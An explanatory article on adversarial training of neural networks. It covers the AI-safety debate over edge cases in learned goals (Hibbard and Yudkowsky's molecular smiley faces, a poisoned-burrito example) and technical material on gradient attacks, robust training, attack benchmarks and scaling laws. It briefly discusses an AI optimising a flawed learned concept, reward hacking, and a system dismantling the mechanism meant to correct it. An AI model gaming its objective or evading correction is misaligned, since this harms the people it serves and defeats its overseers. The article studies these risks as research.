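# Adversarial training with labelled examples: whether it removes edge-case failures in neural networks

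## Edge cases and the proposal to train on them

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning systems more reliable on unusual inputs. Developers look for inputs that a system gets wrong, pair each one with the right answer, and train the system on the pairs, usually making new examples as the system changes. Researchers developed the method for image recognition and have since tried it on game-playing programs and language models. It also bears on the old AI safety problem of how to give a machine good goals. One early proposal was to show the machine labelled examples of good outcomes, and the standard objection concerns strange cases that nobody thought to label.

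A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Most current classifiers are neural networks, mathematical functions with very many adjustable values. Developers supply examples labelled with the right category (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the values until the network's outputs match the labels. Developers hope the network will then work on other inputs too, and up to a point it does. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably classify colour pictures correctly too, but it cannot identify a fish if the training data contained none. CSET adds that people cannot always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a network.

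A network's learned concept is the rule it ends up applying. This may not be the rule the developers had in mind, because many rules fit the same examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates this with numbers. Someone has a concept in mind and answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. Both "all odd numbers" and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" fit these answers, but only the first includes 9, which is not prime.

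With pictures there are far more rival rules. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and since a concept can accept or reject each image independently, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. Labels for ten of the images still leave 2⁶ = 64 concepts that fit all ten. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does the same calculation for images of 256 by 256 pixels. The number of possible images is 2 to the power 65,536, and the number of concepts is 2 to the power of *that* number. Any realistic training set would leave a huge number of concepts that fit it. Which of these the algorithm learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others.

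An edge case is an input or outcome unlike the training examples, where the concept the model learned may differ from the intended one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has found or built to make a model answer wrongly, though the right answer is clear to a careful person. Adversarial examples don't always look like edge cases, and many of the famous ones look completely ordinary.

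### Outside attackers and an AI's own search

The usual worry is an outside attacker. In a demonstration that OpenAI describes, the attacker adds a small, carefully calculated change to a picture of a panda, and a classifier then labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Such changes can still work after the picture is printed. In one case, a classifier labelled a smartphone photo of a printed, altered picture of a washer as a "safe". *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on adversarial examples, explains that these attacks are easy because the calculation used to adjust a network to reduce its error can also be used to adjust the pixels to increase it. Researchers who study these attacks normally specify a threat model, which is the set of changes that the attacker may make.

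Failures can also occur without an attacker. Suppose an AI has learned a concept of a good outcome and searches for whatever scores highest on it. If the concept gives some bizarre object a very high score, a thorough enough search will select that object, even though the search isn't designed to fool the concept. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* therefore argues that a concept that is almost always right on natural inputs is not safe once it drives "an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs".

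Maximising one quantity tends to push unconstrained ones to extremes, an observation Arbital credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. This is why the winning plan would be bizarre and not just slightly off. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* uses the example of an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces. If it has a fixed mass of material, M, and each face has mass m, it can make M/m faces. The score counts faces regardless of size, so smaller faces mean a higher score, and the best plan uses the smallest object that still counts as a smiling face under the concept.

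This difference matters for anyone trying to train the failures away. The altered panda is very close to a real photograph that people have already labelled, but an AI's search can produce anything the AI is able to make, and there may be no labelled example near it. The risk also depends on how hard the system searches. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* counts imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, among the methods with the lowest risk of this kind, because training pushes the system only towards matching the demonstrations. However, such a system can reach only around human performance.

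### The smiling-faces exchange

The best-known illustration of a search going wrong comes from a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wiring the result into more complex machines as the source of their rewards. Smiles were only part of the plan, though retellings often mention nothing else. Hibbard also warned against reducing the goal to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

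Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. The system would appear to work until it had the physical means to build them. Hibbard (2003) replied that this described a crude stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind would develop a model of the world in which human happiness is linked to family life, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich attachment to its mother.

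The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he asked of Hibbard's superintelligence, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard replied in an email of June 5, 2006, that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a system that recognizes human expressions better than any person can and "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do.

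Yudkowsky's reply was partly about timing. In an email of June 6, 2006, he pointed out that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so it never receives the label "not a smile" for one. Once it can make them, the label comes too late, because a vast number of smileys outweighs the frowns of the people watching. Early tests would not expose the problem either. In a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky described an AI that at first makes existing people smile, so the method seems to work.

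The rest of the reply turned on a distinction between telling things apart and classifying them. Any system can tell a smiley from a smiling person, Yudkowsky wrote a week later, because the two images contain different pixels. Whether it puts them in the categories that people intend is another matter, since no pixel carries the category. The essay of 2008 sets this out with two labellings that both fit the training data:

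| Item | When it appears | Intended label | Rival label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | In training | Smile | Smile |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | In training | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A new human smile | Later | Smile | Smile |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | Later | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Molecular smiley faces | Later | Not a smile | Smile |

Yudkowsky liked to pair this with a story, possibly a legend, about a US Army network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest on sunny ones, and the network learned to detect clouds. This was a failure only because the researchers wanted a tank detector. If they had wanted a cloud detector, the same photographs and labels might have produced a tank detector, which they would also have considered a failure.

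In an email of June 7, 2006, Hibbard abandoned hard-wired recognition in favour of recognition that keeps learning from people's agreement, and asked Yudkowsky to attack that stronger version. Hibbard gave the fullest defence of it a week later, arguing that people constantly depend on shared classifications and that there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley is not a human. Hibbard concluded that an AI rewarded for agreeing with humans when it learns classifications will learn to classify as they do, at least where a consensus exists. Yudkowsky had already objected that "agreement" is itself a learned concept, and that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy it.

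Hibbard is right about the particular example. Anyone who has thought of molecular smileys can draw some, label them as negatives and train on them, and a network will learn the difference. His appeal to consensus also shows that the correct label is easy to obtain in this case. But the charge of contradiction fails, because an AI may be able to work out how people classify things while a different concept, fixed earlier by its training, determines what it pursues. The same gap between understanding and motivation came up in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* of 2012. Hibbard said there that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AI safety, replied that "capability does not imply motivation".

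Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, sides with Hibbard in seeing nothing intelligent about reducing happiness to a count of smileys. But he accepts that systems in training do exploit loopholes in the scores developers give them, which is known as reward hacking.

Better labels for smiles would not have fixed the original plan. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose concept covers exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. A powerful enough system could still fix people's faces in a permanent smile and mass-produce copies. Every label in this case is correct, but the developers labelled smiles when they cared about happiness.

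### The poisoned burrito

Arbital gives the example of training an AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The developers show it five burritos as positive examples and five other things as negative examples. None of the negative examples is a poisoned burrito, so nothing in the data would lead a learner that favors the simplest rule to add "and not poisonous".

So the developers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as a negative. The rule must now exclude that burrito, but it can still accept one containing ricin, a poison from castor beans. They add a ricin burrito too. Botulinum toxin and ricin are both proteins, so a rule against poisonous proteins fits all twelve examples. That rule still accepts a burrito containing iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that behaves chemically like the ordinary iodine in table salt.

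This example shows that a learner could fit the labels and still accept iodine-131, but it does not show that a learner will. A system that had already learned a general concept of poison, say from reading about toxicology, might need only the botulinum burrito to reject all three. The example applies best to a learner that starts with almost no knowledge and sees a dozen cases, which is not how developers train large networks today.

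The burrito example shows a problem with labels that the smiley-face example does not. Two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one of them is poisonous, so the correct label has to come from somebody who knows what is in the food. Arbital suggests having the AI stay close to examples that people have approved, instead of listing poisons.

### The proposal and what it depends on

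The alternative is to keep collecting weird cases, label many of them correctly, and train on them. Developers can draw a molecular smiley themselves, or have a program search for things that the current classifier wrongly accepts, and add the results to the training data as negatives. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about timing, because developers label the object before the AI can build it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried a version of this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They were concerned with settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and used as their test case a language system that was supposed to avoid writing about injuries.

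How far adversarial training can go depends on three questions. The first is whether the model learns the cases that developers show it. In the burrito example, this would mean that the trained system reliably rejects botulinum and still accepts good burritos. The network has to fit the new cases without losing the old ones, which may take a larger network or more data.

The test of this training is whether the model then handles cases it was not shown. Generalising from botulinum to ricin is one such test, and generalising to iodine-131 is a harder one. If the network learns something general from each batch of labelled failures, new failures should become rarer and harder to find. If it learns only those examples, a strong enough search will always find more failures, however many batches developers add.

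Training on edge cases also requires someone to label them correctly, which may not always be possible. In image recognition, researchers usually assume that a slightly altered picture keeps the label of the original. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubts that a similar assumption would work for judging how good an arbitrary situation is. Asking people about each situation would be slow and expensive, and human judgment may have adversarial examples of its own. Hibbard's consensus covers the molecular smiley, and presumably the three poisons once somebody has thought of them, but there is no such consensus on cases that raise new moral questions. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American patient whose life support was bitterly disputed in public. Even carefully labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not settle whether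 switching it off was murder, because nobody labelling them would have had to think about life support.

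## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of inputs that the model gets wrong. For images, a program can generate them automatically, using almost the same calculation that trains the network.

That calculation starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on one labelled example. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per adjustable quantity, showing how fast the loss would rise if that quantity increased slightly. During training, the adjustable quantities are the network's internal values, and the algorithm moves each of them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the network fixed and calculates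 the gradient with respect to the input, which gives one number for every pixel value. Moving the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss lowers the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

### The one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that needs only one gradient, the fast gradient sign method:

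altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's parameters and L is the loss. The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The perturbation limit, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the threat model allows to any single value in the image. Because this limit applies to each value separately, the attack changes every value by the full ε, regardless of how large its gradient entry is.

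Goodfellow and colleagues altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness range. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They argued that tiny changes can do this because they add up, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "cat" and a negative total meaning "dog". Its input is a picture the size of those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, so it has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the limit is 8/255, or about 0.031.

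To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them push the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A cat picture with a score of 0.5 therefore drops to −0.46, and the classifier labels it a dog. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, their effects on the score would mostly have cancelled out. The typical shift would be √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.02, and the classifier would still label the picture a cat. The gap widens with larger images. At 64 by 64 pixels, the worst-case shift is four times as large, while the typical random shift only doubles.

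Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of noise, and the networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong. Training on the attack itself reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Real networks, however, are not linear. The most common kinds consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two images lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example shows that a very simple model can have adversarial examples, but it does not fully explain why deep networks have them.

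### The many-step attack

If the loss bends between the original image and the edge of the allowed region, one large step in a fixed direction can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Π is projection, which moves any value past the limit back to it. With a limit of 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region.

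Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack for both training and testing. For training on CIFAR-10, they used a limit of 8 and seven steps of 2, enough to reach the limit and change direction on the way. To check whether the starting point matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. It ended in many different places, but the losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

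### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula with an attack inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | An image and its correct label, drawn from the data |
| δ | The change that the attacker adds to the image |
| S | The set of changes that the threat model allows, such as all those of at most 8/255 per value |
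| L(θ, x + δ, y) | The network's loss on the altered image, measured against the original label |
| max over δ in S | The attacker's choice: the allowed change that gives the highest loss |
| E | The average over the data |
| min over θ | The developers' choice: the internal values that make this average as low as possible |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unmodified images, whereas adversarial training takes the worst loss within a small region around each image and minimises the average of those. If that average were close to zero, hardly any allowed change to any image would fool the network. This would hold for every attack within the threat model, including ones nobody has invented yet.

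Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so in practice PGD stands in for it. The loop goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and their labels.
2. Choose a random starting change for each image, within the limit.
3. Run PGD against the network *as it currently is*, to find an altered version with a high loss.
4. Pair each altered image with the label of its original.
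5. Adjust the network's internal values to lower the loss on these pairs.
6. Take the next batch and attack the adjusted network.

Step 5 treats the altered images as fixed, even though the worst change to each image shifts as the network is updated. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

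Step 3 makes the method computationally intensive because each step of the attack needs its own gradient. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the ten-step attack that is now common, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Researchers report the trained network's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered them. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step attack. Later networks have done considerably better.

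### Where the labels come from

Each altered image keeps the label of its original, so the formula adds the attacker's change δ to x and leaves y unchanged. Nobody looks at the altered images during this loop. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to a process in which the model requests labels for new points, except that a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller.

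It would be hard for people to review every altered image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a hundred passes produce five million altered images. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 14,000 hours.

An inherited label is correct only if the threat model excludes changes that would alter the image's true label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that researchers choose perturbation limits small enough that the true label should not change. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every value by more than half of the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. The inherited label would still be "cat" or "ship", and training would penalise the network for not predicting that label. Even at a limit of 8/255 the assumption sometimes fails, as Bartoldson and colleagues found when they showed altered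 images to people.

Cases like the molecular smiley face have no labelled original from which to take a label, so people have to be involved. In a 2016 blog post called "Red teams", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a process in which one group of people tries to come up with situations where the system would behave badly, and developers then train the system on what the group finds. Redwood Research's project on descriptions of injuries worked similarly, with people writing and judging difficult passages.

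The automatic loop makes millions of examples, but only within a tiny distance of existing data. People can write examples about anything they can think of, but they may miss whole categories of failure. Results from the automatic loop are therefore mostly evidence about whether networks learn from the examples they get. They are much weaker evidence about whether people can label strange cases correctly, because no one sees a strange case in that loop.

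### Why a fixed stock of examples is not enough

Making a large set of adversarial examples once, labelling them, and training on them as ordinary data works badly against new attacks, because an adversarial example is made for a particular network and training changes the network. This method takes much less computation than making new examples throughout training, and it is the closest to the everyday idea of collecting edge cases.

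This happens in the linear classifier, where a stored change matches the signs of the old weights. If retraining flips the signs of half the weights, half of the stored change's effects cancel the other half, and the score no longer moves. The classifier then appears fixed, but an attacker who recalculates the change for the new weights can still move the score by 0.96.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared the two approaches. Their networks used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the attack could alter six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours. One small network trained on the original records plus ten attacked copies, which the researchers had made in advance against an ordinary network. Another trained on fresh attacks throughout training. The figures below are balanced accuracy, where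 random guessing scores 50%. The attacked column shows accuracy under new attacks, made against each finished network at the largest limit tested.

| Training | Unaltered records | Attacked records |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 78.27% | 62.75% |
| Fixed stock | 78.61% | 4.45% |
| Fresh examples | 77.53% | 74.20% |

Training on the fixed stock of altered records left the network far more vulnerable than no adversarial training at all, and this didn't show in its performance on unaltered records. The stored changes may have revealed the labels. The attack changes high earners' records in one direction and low earners' records in the other, so a network can learn to infer the label from the change. A new attack then only has to change records in the opposite direction to fool the network. The comparison covers one dataset and small models, so the size of the effect may well differ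 elsewhere.

Results on other data are similar but less extreme. In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), a network retrained on stored examples resisted about 90% of them, but new ones were still easy to make. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined a method that trained a second network partly on examples made against a first. The second network kept 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, compared with more than 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. The weaker method also used one-step attacks for its fresh examples to save computing power, so the stored examples may not account for the whole gap.

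Training on fresh examples can also fail if the attack that generates them is too predictable. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on the one-step attack with a large perturbation limit learned to handle that attack's narrow range of examples but had no resistance to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a drop in error from 89.4% to 17.9%, but only against the one-step attack.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

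A gradient-based attack can fail because there is no adversarial example within the limit, or because there is one but the gradient doesn't lead to it. In the years after 2014, researchers proposed many defences that turned out to cause the second kind of failure.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually changes none of these digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it. The designers used a special attack to get around this, and the network still kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each brightness value could change by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged but, when calculating the gradient, replaced each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 1% at half the 0.031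 limit and to 0% at the full limit.

Other defences added randomness, for example by randomly resizing each image before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one random size is of little use for the next. Attackers got around this by averaging gradients over many random sizes, which reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Others passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

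Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two exceptions, and it still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at a perturbation limit of 0.031. This is the main reason it became the standard method while most of its rivals disappeared.

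Gradients can also become hidden by accident. Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that training on one-step attacks can produce sharp local bends in the loss around each training image. The one-step attack then generates only weak changes, so the loss on attacked images falls even though the network is no more robust. Changes calculated on a different, undefended network still fool it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, studied a network whose outputs were so large that the probability of the chosen class rounded to 1 and the gradient rounded to zero. Dividing the outputs by a constant changed none of the network's decisions, but PGD then found many more adversarial examples. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), researchers have found hidden gradients under some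 settings even in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues suspect an attack is stuck when its results violate any of three expectations. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack. An attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who cannot. Every attack should succeed when there is no limit on how much the input can be changed.

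### AutoAttack, RobustBench and upper bounds

By 2020, defences were hard to compare because most researchers had tested their own with attacks they had tuned themselves. Croce and Hein created AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third searches for the smallest change that fools the network. The last, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. The attacks run in sequence, each only on images that the network still classifies correctly. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

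RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10, with attacks allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model. If one of these attacks gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

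Each of these figures is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which no allowed change fools the network. An attack that fails on an image may have missed a change that would work. If an attack leaves a network with 600 correct answers out of 1,000, a better attack may reduce this to 550, but the true number can't be above 600 because the network has already got the other 400 wrong. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

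Checking every possible version of a picture is infeasible. With a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, each of the picture's 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to about 10 to the power 3,780 versions. Some methods instead prove a lower bound on a network's robustness, but Croce and colleagues note that these often greatly underestimate it.

Saving computation also pushes up the reported accuracies. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for much of their work because it needs far less computation than AutoAttack, but it gives accuracies about one percentage point higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computation by leaving out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40 and testing only a quarter of the images.

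### Recent work on evaluation

Much of the 2026 work on evaluation concerns what a single figure at a single limit leaves out. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every PGD step on 3,000 clothing images for each of several networks. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies showed similar rises in loss and similar gradient steadiness. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better.

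Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack does not show how close it has come to the worst case, so a model may score highly because its defence is strong or because the attack is weak. They built on AttackBench, a system described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that scores attacks by how close they come to the smallest change that fools a model. They ran a large pool of such attacks on 30 models and used the best result for each image as their reference. They then selected small teams of attacks that came close to this reference with a reasonable amount of computation.

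For changes limited per pixel value, as in the main RobustBench table, AutoAttack was close to the reference. On the eight CIFAR-10 models held back for testing, it scored between 99.0 and 99.7 out of 100, and the new teams scored between 99.6 and 99.9. So the published figures for this threat model are probably close to what the best current attacks would give. But the reference is only the best result from the attacks in the pool, and a new kind of attack could lower it.

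The choice of limit made more difference. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit on the overall size of the change, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. They recommend reporting robust accuracy as a curve over all limits. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem by using measurements from a test that needs little computation to estimate how fragile a model will be at larger limits.

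## The view that enough examples and larger networks will suffice

On the optimistic view, adversarial examples persist because developers have trained networks that are too small on too little data. Christiano stated this view in its best-known form in 2018, in an online exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected gradient-based training to keep leaving "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, and he expected that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

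*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes Christiano's reply that a network probably has to be larger to classify *all* slightly altered images correctly than to classify *most* of them, and that a larger network needs more data. With enough of both, he wrote, adversarial training "would probably be robust to adversarial perturbations". He called this the most reasonable guess at the time and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

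This forecast covers only small changes to natural images. Christiano proposed handling the strange inputs that an AI's own search produces by training on them, and continuing to do so as the system changes and produces new ones. He accepted that this isn't good enough where a single error could be irreversible, for example if the system dismantles the mechanism that is supposed to correct it. In those cases, he hoped the system would only need to stay well clear of disastrous actions. This is an easier target than matching human judgement in every detail, and many different networks might manage it.

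Another participant objected that an AI doing a task as big as preventing a nuclear war can't treat avoiding disaster as a separate, bounded part of the job, because every decision involves it. This is a serious problem for ambitious uses, but it matters less for a system with a narrow job, which can refuse anything doubtful with little loss.

Christiano compared the goal to an encryption library, which takes effort to get working but then lets its users keep up with faster computers just by raising its security settings. He put the chance that AI alignment is like this at more than one in three, a much weaker claim than the one he made about images.

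### Richer data

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a related argument about the kind of data that networks get. In an online discussion of whether human values are fragile, Shah said that image datasets are too poor to teach a network human concepts. The network learns concepts that predict the labels, but they aren't the ones people care about. (Researchers call such a pattern a non-robust feature if a tiny change to the image can reverse it.)

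Shah proposed training the system on more images in more conditions, combined with touch and perhaps sound, and letting it act on the world and observe the results. He expected a system trained this way to understand objects much as people do, and not to be fooled by a partly hidden object or a picture of a baseball pasted onto an ocean scene. He did not know how much data this would take.

A critic in the same discussion replied that a system can become very good at predicting images even if its concept of similarity differs from people's, and that nobody knows how to check whether it does. The critic agreed that richer data would probably produce a humanlike concept of a tree, but did not expect this to carry over to values. Shah had not claimed that it would, and said he didn't know what dataset would teach a system what people value, partly because it isn't clear what they do value.

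### Why robustness can need more examples

A mathematical argument supports the part of Christiano's forecast that concerns data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial task with two classes. Each input has d values. One class is centred on θ, a list of d numbers typically about 1 in size, and the other on −θ. An example is its class's centre plus random noise in every value. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d, so any single value is very weak evidence of the class.

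Suppose d is 10,000, every number in θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. One linear classifier uses the values of a single example from the first class as its weights, and a second uses the average of 100 examples. The table shows how each classifier scores a new example from the first class, where a positive score is correct.

| | One example | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10,000 | 10,000 |
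| Typical random variation | 2,600 | 560 |
| Drop in score if an attacker may change each value by 0.25 | 10,200 | 2,500 |

Without an attacker, both classifiers are almost always right. The weights learned from a single example are mostly noise, but the effects of that noise largely cancel out on a new example. An attacker can make those effects add up, as with the cat-and-dog classifier. The single-example classifier then gets about half its answers wrong, while the other is still right by a wide margin.

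Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has. One example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, where ε is the perturbation limit. With fewer than ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor, any algorithm gets nearly half of the attacked inputs wrong.

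The proof gives the attacker the same examples as the learner. The attacker uses them to calculate the best estimate of θ, then subtracts it from new members of the first class and adds it to new members of the second. After these changes, no one can use the training data to tell the two classes apart. When there are few examples, noise keeps the best estimate of each number in θ close to zero, so the whole change fits within the limit. With more examples, the estimate grows until the change exceeds the limit.

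The number of extra examples needed depends on the data, however. In a second artificial task, every value is either 1 or −1, and a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust accuracy. Images in MNIST are nearly black and white, and a similar step greatly reduced the number of examples networks needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

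Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that, under attack, classified nearly all of its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. On unaltered test images, its accuracy was about 87%. The network was evidently large enough to fit its training examples, but much of its robustness didn't carry over to new images. This gap would be expected if the dataset was too small, but it doesn't prove that more images would have closed it.

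### Why robustness can need a larger network

A straight line can separate two groups of points and still cut through small squares drawn around each point. If the squares stand for all the changes an attacker may make, a robust classifier has to separate the squares, which can take a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. Ordinary training could make even small networks accurate, but small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned the task, and their loss on attacked images kept falling as they grew. The researchers hoped that still larger networks would improve their CIFAR-10 result.

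Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general version of this relationship between size and robustness. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. A low value means that small changes to the input have only small effects. Suppose a model with p adjustable values fits n noisy examples, each with d values. Then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

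Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

When a model has as many adjustable values as examples (p = n), the bound is √d. The bound falls to a constant only when the model has about n × d adjustable values. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with 1% of that number would have a bound ten times as high.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is therefore very unlikely to match a long list of random labels of 1 and −1. A single function with Lipschitz constant K matches all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/K²). A model with p adjustable values can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of matching all the labels, p must be at least about nd/K², which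 is the same inequality rearranged.

The law applies only to models that fit noisy training labels so closely that they memorise some of the random errors. Without this condition, a small, smooth model could learn the true rule. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers might avoid the law by stopping training before the network starts to memorise noise.

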